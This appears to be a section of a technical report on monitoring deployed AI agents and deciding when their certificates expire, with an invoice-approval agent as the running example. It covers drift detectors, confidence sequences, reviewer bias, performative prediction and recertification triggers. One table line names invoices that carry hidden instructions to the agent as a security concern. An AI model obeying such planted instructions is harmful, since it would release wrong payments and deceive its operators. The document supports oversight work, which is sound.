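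If the true error rate rises to 10%, the expected delay before the alarm depends on the number of cases checked each week. With 200 cases a week, the limit is 9.6%, so 20 errors set off the alarm. The chance of at least 20 errors is 53% each week, so the expected delay is 1/0.53, or about two weeks. With 50 cases a week, the limit is 14.2% and the chance of reaching it is only 12% each week, so the expected delay is about eight weeks.

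| Cases reviewed per week | Alarm limit | Errors needed | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 standard errors | 20 | 1.9 weeks | 7 years |
| 200 | 2 standard errors | 17 | 1.3 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 50 | 3 standard errors | 8 | 8.2 weeks | 6 years |
| 50 | 2 standard errors | 6 | 2.6 weeks | 26 weeks |

The company handles about 230 invoices a week, so an eight-week delay means roughly 95 extra errors and a two-week delay about 22. But reviewing 200 invoices a week would mean checking nearly all of the agent's work. With 50 reviews a week, accepting two false alarms a year would shorten the delay from eight weeks to less than three, which is probably worthwhile if investigating an alarm takes an afternoon.

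Larger changes take less time to detect. If the agent ignores the new approval limit, its error rate rises from 5% to about 14.5%, and the company would detect this in a little over two weeks on average with 50 reviews a week. It could detect the change much faster by reviewing a few invoices between €5,000 and €10,000 every week, since the agent would get all of them wrong.

The weekly rule discards evidence from earlier weeks. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it by updating a score after every reviewed case:

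S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

To look for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the company sets x_t to ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, after an error and to ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05, after a correct decision. The score stays near zero while errors are rare and climbs when they become frequent. If the company sets the alarm level to give one false alarm in six years, the detection delay is about 220 cases by a standard approximation. With 50 reviews a week, that is four and a half weeks instead of eight. The advantage is smaller if the actual increase differs from the one the company chose.

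### Two general-purpose error detectors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) needs no assumption about the size of the increase. After i cases, it calculates the error rate p_i since the detector started and its standard error s_i = √[p_i(1 − p_i)/i]. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when their sum was lowest, gives a warning at two standard errors and signals a change when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

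Because p_i includes the whole history, a long good record slows detection. If the agent has had exactly 5% errors in 2,000 reviewed cases and the rate then rises to 10%, DDM needs about 500 more cases to detect the change. After 10,000 cases at 5%, it needs almost 1,000.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, drops old cases once they no longer resemble recent ones. It considers different ways of dividing its window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than ε, it signals a change and discards the older cases. In its basic form,

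ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2]

Here n is the total number of cases and δ controls how often the detector gives false alarms. With 2,000 older cases, 200 newer ones and a δ of 0.002, ε is about 20 percentage points. More new cases would lower ε, but never below about 6 points, so this version would probably never detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Versions that account for the low variance of rare errors can detect smaller increases.

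Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors, including these two. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift and introduced one change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each combination of dataset and type of change. They tuned each detector on the other six datasets, which is realistic because a company can't tune a detector on a change that hasn't happened yet. The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes:

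| Detector | Input fields rearranged | High values of one field removed | One class made rarer | One class given a new correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DDM | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

SEED and STEPD, two other error-based detectors, were the most consistent. The type of change closest to the approval limit is a new correct answer for one class. Even SEED scored only 0.37 on these changes and found 58% of them. Another detector, GMA, found nearly all the changes of every type, but over 90% of its alarms were false.

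The low scores partly reflect the length of the datasets, which contained up to 100,000 cases and only one change each. One correct alarm and three false ones would give a precision of 25%. But if those alarms were spread over 50,000 cases, a company that reviews 200 cases a week would get three false alarms in almost five years, which it might find acceptable.

The experiment also differs from the invoice company in other ways. The researchers counted a detection as timely if it came within 500 to 2,500 cases of the end of a change, depending on the dataset. At 50 reviews a week, 500 cases take ten weeks and 2,500 take almost a year. Their classifier also learned from each case as it arrived, so its error rate could fall again before a detector flagged the change. An agent with fixed instructions would keep making the same mistake. The detectors also received every correct answer immediately.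 The next section covers how a company obtains these answers and how reliable they are.

### Harmful changes and continuous checking

A company that checks its agent every week is likely to get a false alarm eventually. If each weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A lower false-alarm rate for each test slows the increase, but the probability still grows for as long as the weekly tests continue.

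*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that allow a deployed model to be checked continuously. The tests detect a significant increase in a chosen measure of risk, such as the error rate or calibration error, so they are not triggered by changes that do little harm. They use confidence sequences, which are intervals recalculated as data arrive. With a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%, however long the checking continues.

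A simpler method shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the company can tolerate an error rate of up to 7%. In week t, it takes all the cases reviewed so far and calculates the probability of at least that many errors if the true rate were 7%. It raises an alarm if this probability is below

0.05 / [t × (t + 1)]

The limits for successive weeks are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which add up to 5% over an unlimited number of weeks. So if the true rate never exceeds 7%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A rise from 5% to 6% is a real change, but the company has decided in advance to tolerate it.

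If the agent has a 10% error rate from its first day and reviewers check 200 cases a week, they would expect 20 errors in the first week. The corresponding probability is about 7%, which is too high for an alarm. By the end of the third week, they would expect 60 errors in 600 cases, and the probability would be 0.38%, just under that week's limit.

The simple method works badly if the agent deteriorates later. If the error rate is 5% for a year and then rises to 10%, the overall rate will take another 35 weeks to reach 7%. The company needs a method that checks possible starting dates for the change instead of averaging over the whole deployment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies such a method to deployed models whose errors increase at an unknown time. The more the average loss rises, the sooner the method is expected to detect the change.

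No test of this kind can determine the right tolerance. An agent may start paying fraudulent invoices while its overall error rate stays below 7%, so the company may want to track serious errors separately, with a much lower limit.

### Checking known dependencies

The company can check directly whether a fact in the agent's instructions is out of date, without waiting for errors. Deciding which facts matter is difficult, since instructions often contain amounts, links and version numbers that appear only as examples or background.

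*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agent skills, which are written procedures that an agent uses for tasks such as testing or deploying software. Its program, SkillGuard, searches a skill for web addresses, software versions, settings and similar details. A language model then labels each detail as operational if the procedure depends on it and incidental otherwise. For example, a version number is operational in a command that installs that version but incidental in a comment. SkillGuard keeps the type, value and location of each operational detail as a "contract".

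When the program receives a list of known changes, it compares the old value in each change with the contracts. It raises an alarm if the types are compatible and the values match, or if they share enough meaningful words. Without a list, it checks the contracts against public sources where it can, for example by looking up a software package or opening a link.

The researchers also built a benchmark, DriftBench, with 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. It has 174 changes generated by a language model, 107 real ones from software registries and change logs, and 599 controls in which nothing important changed. They compared SkillGuard with several alternatives:

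| Method | Known changes found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probes that test every value | 30% | 40% |
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Extracting requirements in one pass with a language model | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best language model | 76% | 0% |
| Simulated full run of each skill | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard gave no false alarms in the 599 controls, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate at 0.6%. But 49 of the controls were identical copies and 300 had only formatting changes. The hardest 250 changed a value the skill didn't depend on, and for these alone the upper limit is 1.5%. Fan and colleagues do not say how many cases the plain probes' 40% rate is based on. The two other text-based methods also had no false alarms, so SkillGuard's main advantage over them is that it found more changes.

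The 76% figure is less certain than the size of the benchmark suggests. A breakdown by type covers 42 changes, of which SkillGuard found 32. It found all eight changes to web addresses and software versions, but only three of five changes to data formats and two of three changes to login methods. The 76% also came from the best of five language models, and the others found between 24% and 62%.

SkillGuard performed worse when it wasn't given information about what had changed. In a live check of 49 skills, 22 of which were out of date, it correctly flagged 12 and wrongly flagged 2, so it found 55% of the outdated skills and raised false alarms on 7% of the current ones. Fan and colleagues later judged both false alarms to be real changes, but kept the original figures as their main result. SkillGuard missed some changes because it had not classified a detail as operational, and others because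 no public source could confirm them.

The invoice company could apply the same idea to its own rules. If the agent's instructions are to release matching invoices of up to €10,000, a program could compare that limit with the finance department's current policy every morning. If finance had updated the policy, the program would detect the lower limit on the day it took effect, before a reviewer found any wrong payments. It would not detect that the warehouse had started recording deliveries a day early, because the delivery field would still exist and the written policy would be the same.

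## Measuring an agent in service

A detector that tracks an agent's error rate needs someone to determine which decisions were wrong. After deployment, this information arrives late, covers only some cases and depends on the reviewer. The agent can also influence it, because staff may copy its decisions and the event log records those decisions like any others.

### What there is to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The American standards agency NIST published the report as AI 800-4. The last column of the table below applies each kind to the invoice agent.

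| Kind of monitoring | Question | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of invoices handled correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours in which the agent can't reach the supplier records |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether managers understand why the agent escalated an invoice |
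| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | Invoices that contain hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and internal rules? | Payments released above the approval limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Effect of delayed payments on small suppliers |

A certificate that states an accuracy depends mostly on the first kind. Here the practitioners reported that they often lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, that drift was hard to detect, and that tracking performance over a long period took a lot of work. They also asked how to set a baseline and how far performance could fall before someone had to act. Rao and colleagues collected these problems but did not measure how common each one is.

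### Late and partial evidence

If the invoice company judges payments by whether anyone disputes them within two months, and an update at the start of month 15 makes the agent err more often, the company won't have complete figures for month 15 until the end of month 17. By then the agent will have handled another 2,000 invoices.

Human review is faster but still takes time. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the agent that interviews job candidates for micro1, reviewers took about seven days after the interviews to finish half of a typical batch, and several weeks to finish the rest. Figures from an unfinished batch can mislead. The firm's summary put the rate of critical failures in late August at 0%, but with only 35 recordings, the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

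Reviewers also see only a fraction of the work. The firm's records imply between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week, so the 2,611 scored recordings are fewer than four in every thousand interviews. That is enough if reviewers check a random sample, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of cases checked, but it is a problem if those cases differ from the rest.

For example, suppose the invoice agent releases 900 payments in a month and escalates 100. Reviewers check 50 of each and find two wrong releases and five needless escalations. Pooling the reviews gives an error rate of 7%. But releases make up nine tenths of the work, so the correct estimate is

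0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%

If the company relied on managers' comments about the escalations they receive, it would learn nothing about wrongly released payments. Complaints are selective too. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

### Separating the reviewer from the agent

At micro1, the choice of reviewer affected scores more than the date of the interview did. Reviewers scored nine aspects of each recording, such as conversation structure, audio quality and latency (how long the agent takes to respond). Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index. An interview's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in this index, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

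They treat each score as a sum:

score = state of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise

To separate the first two terms, different reviewers have to score cases from the same batch. Suppose Anna scores every interview in April, and her scores average 80 points. In June, Ben joins, and each of them scores half of the batch. Anna's average is 84 and Ben's is 76, so the overall average is still 80 even though the agent has improved. Both reviewers scored the same agent in June, so the eight-point gap between them reflects their standards. The four-point rise in Anna's average since April is the agent's improvement on her scale.

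If Ben had replaced Anna in June, the company would have only her 80 and his 76, and could not tell whether the agent had become worse or Ben was stricter. The overlap can also be indirect. If Ben later shares a batch with Carla, the company can compare Carla with Anna through him.

The method assumes that no reviewer is more likely than another to get harder interviews, which a company can ensure by assigning interviews at random. It also assumes that each reviewer's standards stay the same over time.

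At micro1, one reviewer scored recordings from every batch. A second reviewer, who was 0.79 standard deviations stricter on the index, scored about half of each batch from 21 May on. The raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations between 9 May and 10 August, but the second reviewer's lower scores had pulled it down by 0.34. After adjustment for the reviewers, the rise was 0.48. From late March to the end of the period, the adjusted and smoothed index rose by 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

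The gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, which is more variation than chance would explain. The first reviewer's scores, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly faster than the adjusted scores of both reviewers. This is the best evidence that the adjustment did not create the improvement, but it doesn't rule out that the first reviewer became more lenient.

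A company has to estimate the difference in strictness between reviewers separately for each measure. The second reviewer scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, yet flagged critical failures less often, by 2.2 percentage points within the same batches. Zhang and Esposito would apply the same method to AI judges and treat each new version as a new reviewer. If the invoice company upgrades a model that checks its agent's work, it should have the old and new versions score some of the same cases.

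The index also did not reflect important changes in critical failures. Their adjusted rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. After a release in April, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Some of these failures may have been in the recording system, because a candidate who reconnected could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

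In tests of an unreleased version, the reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine detailed scores barely changed. A checklist covers only the problems its designers thought of, so asking reviewers for a general judgment is also useful.

### Support tickets and a changing population

Zhang and Esposito compared the reviewers' scores with complaints, which don't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, candidates filed an average of 46 support tickets a day about interviews, and users filed 312 a day about technical issues. Interview tickets rose slightly, by an amount chance could explain, while the number of interviews roughly doubled. Interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews.

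The comparison with technical tickets controls for changes that affect both types of ticket, such as a new way of counting them, but not for changes in how readily candidates complain about interviews. The ticket data begin only in May, so they can't confirm the rise in critical failures during April. They support the conclusion that the agent improved over the summer, but they don't confirm how much.

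The candidates changed as well. The share of interviews for software roles rose in spring, when critical failures increased. The summer improvement coincided with a fall in the number of candidates who came through referrals, which began in June. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April and 44% in August. Candidates from other sources might have had better equipment or internet connections, but nobody can check this from the recordings.

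Zhang and Esposito doubt that the population explains all of the improvement, because scores rose mainly in areas the engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, while speech pacing and interruption handling, which the engineers had not worked on, stayed the same. This is reasonable evidence, though only the improvement in conversation structure remains statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine areas.

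The invoice company can avoid this uncertainty by storing the amount, currency and supplier with each review. When more foreign-currency invoices lower overall accuracy from 98% to 94%, as in the earlier example, the company can recalculate accuracy with the original share of such invoices. The result is again 98%, which shows that the mix of invoices changed but the agent's performance on each kind did not.

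### How long a result stays informative

An evaluation describes the agent at one time, and the uncertainty about its current state grows afterwards. Suppose its reliability moves up or down by a random amount each week, and that this weekly movement has variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, the variance s weeks later is

P + qs

The standard deviation is the square root of this, so the uncertainty grows quickly at first and then more slowly. A result has lost much of its value once the standard deviation reaches D, the size of a change that would matter to the company. This happens after

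s = (D² − P) / q

Zhang and Esposito set D to 0.20 standard deviations of the index, the change that followed the April release and the largest they observed after any release. Between releases, the index moved by a typical 0.086 standard deviations a week, so q is about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that P was about 0.003. The formula then gives

(0.040 − 0.003) / 0.0074 = 5 weeks

Five weeks after the agent's last evaluation, even without a new release, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did after the April release.

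The 95% interval for this horizon runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Fourteen batches are too few for a precise estimate of q, and the index moved in a few jumps instead of drifting steadily. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. Part of it may come from the reviewer adjustment, which assumes a constant gap of 0.79 between the reviewers. The gaps in these two batches were 0.66 and 0.53, which would account for about 0.07 of the jump.

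The change log does not explain the rest. Somebody may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the vendor may have updated the model without renaming it, or the candidates may have changed. When Zhang and Esposito excluded this jump and the three releases, the remaining movement was consistent with no drift. The five-week figure therefore depends heavily on one unexplained event at one firm. Another company can use the method but needs its own estimate of q.

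### How often to evaluate

Practitioners at the NIST workshops asked how often they should monitor and whether "continuous" monitoring really had to be continuous. The answer depends on what evaluations and errors cost. If a batch of reviews costs c and the company evaluates every h weeks, it spends c/h a week on evaluation. Longer intervals save money but leave the company relying on older results. The variance added by drift starts at zero after each evaluation and reaches qh just before the next, so it averages qh/2. If each unit of variance costs k a week through poor decisions, the total weekly cost that depends on the interval is

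c/h + kqh/2

As h grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

h = √(2c / (kq))

Suppose a batch costs $4,000 and an estimate that is wrong by one standard deviation costs $50,000 a week. The table shows the total weekly cost for two rates of drift:

| Weeks between evaluations | q = 0.01 | q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,250 | $5,000 |
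| 2 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $8,500 |

With the slower drift, the best interval between evaluations is four weeks. If q is four times as large, the best interval is two weeks. Because q is a variance, quadrupling it only doubles the typical weekly movement, from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

The table also shows that the company doesn't need to know q precisely. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by 25%. Zhang and Esposito's 95% interval for weekly movement runs from about half their estimate to about twice it. If the true value were at either end, a company that used their estimate in this formula would pay about 30% more than necessary. They did not calculate the best interval for micro1, because they did not know c or k.

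The formula assumes that sampling error in each batch is small compared with the drift between batches, which may not be true for the invoice company. With 200 reviews and 95% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If accuracy typically moves by half a point a week, four weeks of drift add only one point. In that case, the full formula, which includes sampling error, gives a shorter interval than the simple one.

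More frequent evaluation helps only if someone acts on the results. Over the five-month study, micro1 received new scores about every two weeks but released changes to the agent three times. Critical failures stayed high for weeks after the April release. Faster repairs might have helped more than additional reviews. The next section covers how a company should decide when a certificate expires if nobody evaluates the agent.

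### When the agent shapes its own evidence

After deployment, the agent makes many of the decisions recorded in the event log. A company that uses that log to test the next version is partly testing whether the new version agrees with the old one.

An agent that keeps to the old approval limit gets 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong each month. If the company treats every payment that went through as correct, the measured accuracy is 100% instead of 90%. If people independently decide a random fifth of the cases and the log supplies the answers for the rest, it is

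0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 100% = 98%

This figure is above the 97% in the certificate. A new version that applied the correct limit would look worse than the old one, because its decisions would differ from the log on 80 invoices a month.

Having a person approve each decision doesn't necessarily solve this, because people tend to accept suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can raise a score. Crowdworkers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help, and another saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against those of the group that saw the suggestions.

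The full experiment had 410 participants and also tested other ways of presenting the suggestions, a second model and a second set of conversations. People who saw suggestions were no faster than those who did not, but felt more confident, so measuring speed or confidence would not have revealed the effect. A second model may not be an independent check, because GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with the unaided group.

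Some of the increase could be a real improvement, if the suggestions drew attention to labels that the unaided group had missed. The experiment had no independent standard to check this against. It also used crowdworkers on a task where several answers were plausible. Clerks who apply a €5,000 limit have less room for interpretation, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Deciding whether a new supplier looks suspicious is more like the task in the experiment.

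In these examples, the agent changes the record of what was correct, but it can also change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Suppose the risk of default for a certain kind of applicant is 8% plus a fifth of whatever risk the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 8%, and 9.6% of these applicants default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10%, where the predicted and actual rates match. Perdomo and colleagues call the model at that point performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.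 They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes, but otherwise it may never settle.

A stable model is not always the best one. The bank's 10% forecast is accurate, but part of that risk comes from the interest rate the bank set in response to the forecast. A test on the bank's own records would show no fault. The relevant measure for a certificate is performative risk, Perdomo and colleagues' term for a model's expected error on the data that result from using it. A holdout collected before deployment can't measure this risk if the agent changes how suppliers or staff behave.

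Under some conditions, a company can calculate its model's influence on outcomes from its retraining history. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the outcome as a part that doesn't depend on the model plus β times the prediction. In the bank example, the first part is 8% and β is 0.2. The bank's predictions rose by 1.6 points in the first round of retraining and 0.32 in the second, and the ratio 0.32/1.6 equals β. But if the economy changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates β, so a company whose process is drifting can't use it to tell how much of a change its own agent caused.

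Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that once agents recommend changes, workers and business partners adapt, so the next event log no longer comes from the distribution the model was trained on. They conclude that researchers should test agents both before deployment and after people have adapted to them.

### Leaving a random share of cases to people

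One remedy is to keep the agent away from a random share of cases. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues studied this for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). A high score prompts treatment, and treatment lowers the patient's risk. If analysts then retrain the score on these patients without allowing for the treatment, the new version underestimates their risk. The researchers propose that a random group of patients receive no score and that analysts train the next version on this group. They call this group a holdout set, but it differs from a temporal holdout, which can contain cases that an earlier version of the agent influenced.

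The group has to be large enough to train a good score, but its members miss the benefit of the current one. For N patients, of whom n receive no score, the total cost is

n × (cost per patient without a score) + (N − n) × (cost per patient with a score trained on n patients)

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to pre-eclampsia, a high-blood-pressure complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best group size was 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,172 with the first method and 8,164 with the second), so the exact size matters little. The calculation used artificial data designed to resemble the real patients.

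The best holdout size grows more slowly than the population. If the score's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the holdout size, the best n grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a health service with 40,000 pregnancies would need a holdout of about 3,200, or 8%. A small organization therefore has to give up a larger share of the benefit.

Withholding a useful score from patients raises an ethical objection. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the score becomes less accurate for everyone unless it is withheld from some patients, though they accept that in some settings withholding it from even one would be unacceptable. The objection is weaker for invoices, where the main cost is the clerks' time. If the company leaves 5% of its invoices to clerks at €5 per decision, it pays about €250 a month.

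Those 50 invoices would reveal a missed rule change quickly. The company can run the agent on them silently and compare its decisions with the clerks'. If the finance department lowers the limit and the agent ignores it, about five of the 50 will show the error in the first month, and there is only a 0.5% chance that none will. The sample is less useful for detecting small changes in accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about six percentage points for one month's sample and 1.7 for a year's.

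If the company only needs to know whether decisions follow its policy, it can have reviewers decide a random sample of invoices without seeing what the agent did. The agent still handles them, so the company keeps the full benefit of using it. Blind review is not enough when the outcome depends on the action. To learn whether an early call to a supplier prevents disputes, the company has to leave some suppliers to clerks who don't make the call.

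A random share loses much of its value if the clerks learn how the agent decides and start to copy it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some staff only to cases without the score, as long as those staff haven't already started copying the agent. The invoice company would then need to check that these clerks are no stricter than their colleagues, for example by giving both groups some of the same past invoices.

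The clerks' cases also can't show what would happen without the agent. If dishonest suppliers learn that the agent releases small payments easily and start splitting their invoices, some of the split invoices will reach the clerks too. The company can still use these cases to measure how well the agent handles the invoices that now arrive, but not how many of the false ones the agent attracted.

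## Designing recertification triggers

Monitoring can reveal that a process or an agent has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the certificate is still valid. Recertification triggers let people make part of that decision in advance. A trigger is a stated event, measurement or date that requires the company to repeat some or all of the certification tests.

Researchers have written little about how to choose triggers. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. Only 14 (5.3%) deal mainly with how long evidence stays valid, compared with 105 on how agents behave in tests. One reviewer selected the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

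Mirto and colleagues argue that evidence needs explicit expiry conditions that specify which changes invalidate it, which monitoring signals count as a warning, and what the company must then retest. Without these conditions, monitoring can detect a change, but nobody can tell from it whether there is still enough evidence to support the agent.

### Three kinds of trigger

A known change, such as a new approval limit or model version, is the quickest trigger because the company can act before the agent makes a mistake. But this works only if somebody records the change and recognizes that it matters. The change log won't show that a vendor silently updated its model or that warehouse staff started recording deliveries a day early.

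A measurement that crosses a limit can reveal such changes even when no one knows the cause. But detection is delayed, because the agent usually has to make errors and reviewers have to find them first. This method also misses changes in anything the company doesn't measure.

An expiry date triggers recertification without any information about what has changed. It limits how long an unnoticed change can last, but that limit may be long, and certificates expire even when nothing is wrong.

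Suppose the invoice agent ignores the lower approval limit and gets about 23 invoices a week wrong. If the finance department tells the agent's owner about the new limit, the company can prevent these errors from the first day. If the company relies on 50 reviews a week, the alarm takes a little over two weeks on average, and the agent makes about 50 wrong payments in that time. If it relies only on a certificate that lasts 11 weeks, and the limit changes at a random time, the average delay is five and a half weeks and the agent makes almost 130 wrong payments.

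### The aviation rule for software tools

Developers of aircraft software use other programs to write and check their code. If a program takes over a check from an engineer, a fault in that program can let an error through. DO-330, a standard that the aviation standards body RTCA issued in December 2011, describes how to qualify such a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for a stated use. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

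| Case | What the applicant has to do | Comparable case for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Confirm that the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and that the required level of assurance is no higher | The agent, its rules and its systems stay the same |
| Only the environment has changed | Show that the test environment still represents the one in use, and review the user's own checks of the tool | The company installs a new release of its invoicing software |
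| The tool has changed | Analyze the impact of the change to identify what needs checking again | Engineers edit the instructions or switch to a new model |

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, compares these rules with the documents that govern AI agents and stresses that the applicant has the burden of proof. After a change in the environment, the old qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A change matters if it affects how the tool's output supports the certification objectives, whatever its size. By this test, editing one number in the approval policy matters a great deal, while moving the whole supplier archive to a new server may not matter at all.

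Accounts of the rule for a changed tool differ slightly. Zietsman writes that the tool needs requalification, with the impact analysis limiting its scope, while Pothon mentions only an analysis to identify the necessary checks. For tools that qualified under an older standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) also calls for an impact analysis after a change to the tool or its environment. So the applicant must analyze the effects of a change but does not automatically have to repeat every test.

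DO-330's division of labor is also useful for agents. According to Pothon, a tool's user can assess a change in the environment without involving its developer. The invoice company could likewise test its agent with new invoicing software without the model vendor's help.

Impact analysis is much harder for a language model than for a conventional program. Engineers who change one function of a code checker can trace which results depend on it, but nobody can reliably tell from a new sentence in an agent's instructions which invoices the agent will treat differently. Zietsman accepts that aviation's rules don't work for AI systems as a whole, and proposes applying them to the governing documents instead. An agent's standing instructions, for example, would state which events end their validity, how long they can remain in force and who must start a review. An auditor can check a fixed text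 for these statements, but their presence doesn't show that the agent follows the instructions.

### Lists of changes and exact versions

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in a September 2026 draft, is a certificate with both an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it. The list would ordinarily include:

- a new area of work
- actions with more serious consequences
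- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate to each other
- a change of model or harness that can alter the tested behavior

In one example, a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a bank's payment agent. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee can see the suspension the same day.

Hsu and colleagues want the scheme to distinguish changes that void a Profile from those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect. Sorting changes this way is difficult because it is usually unknown whether a new model "can alter tested behavior" until someone tests it. They list the choice between full and limited retesting among their open research questions.

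Their default also differs from aviation's. If a change is not on the list, the Profile stays in force until its expiry date. In a footnote, they consider reversing this default by revoking every Profile after a set number of days unless someone reasserts it or revalidates it with fresh information. That would be closer to DO-330, but the rule would be pointless if owners renewed Profiles without checking for changes.

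Under the proposal, a material change to a shared platform voids the platform's own Profile and those of all agents built on it. At a bank where thousands of employees build agents, one update could end thousands of certificates at once. Hsu and colleagues therefore want platforms to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update affects only the agents that use the changed part.

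Some proposals tie a certificate to an exact version of an agent. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes a system that limits what AI agents may buy, sell and delegate according to their scores in robustness tests. The system registers a hash of each agent's architecture and weights. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any edit to the data changes it. Any modification voids the certification, so nobody can certify one agent and then quietly deploy another.

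A hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A company that uses a model through a vendor's online service can't calculate the hash, because it never receives the weights. A hash also covers only the files that go into it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. If someone misconfigured such a rule after certification, a hash of the model's weights would stay the same.

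If the invoice company can't inspect the model, it could run the agent on the same 200 stored invoices every night and count the decisions that differ from the originals. If a silent update alters decisions on 2% of invoices, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 decisions will change. Language models can give different answers to the same input even without an update, so the company first has to measure how many decisions normally change.

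### When a certificate should expire

Baxi proposes that a certified robustness score should count for less as it gets older. If R is the score at certification and t is the time since then, the effective score is

R × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the decay rate, which can be any positive number. When the effective score drops below the threshold for a permission level, the agent must pass a new audit to keep that level.

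The slope of this exponential decay, −λR × e^(−λt), is steepest at the start, although Baxi writes that the decay is slow at first and then accelerates. With a score of 0.97 and a λ of 0.1 per month, the effective score falls by 0.092 in the first month and by 0.031 in the twelfth. If the threshold is 0.95, the agent falls below it after six days. A curve such as R × e^(−(t/10)²), with t in months, would match Baxi's description, falling by 0.010 in the first month and 0.079 in the sixth.

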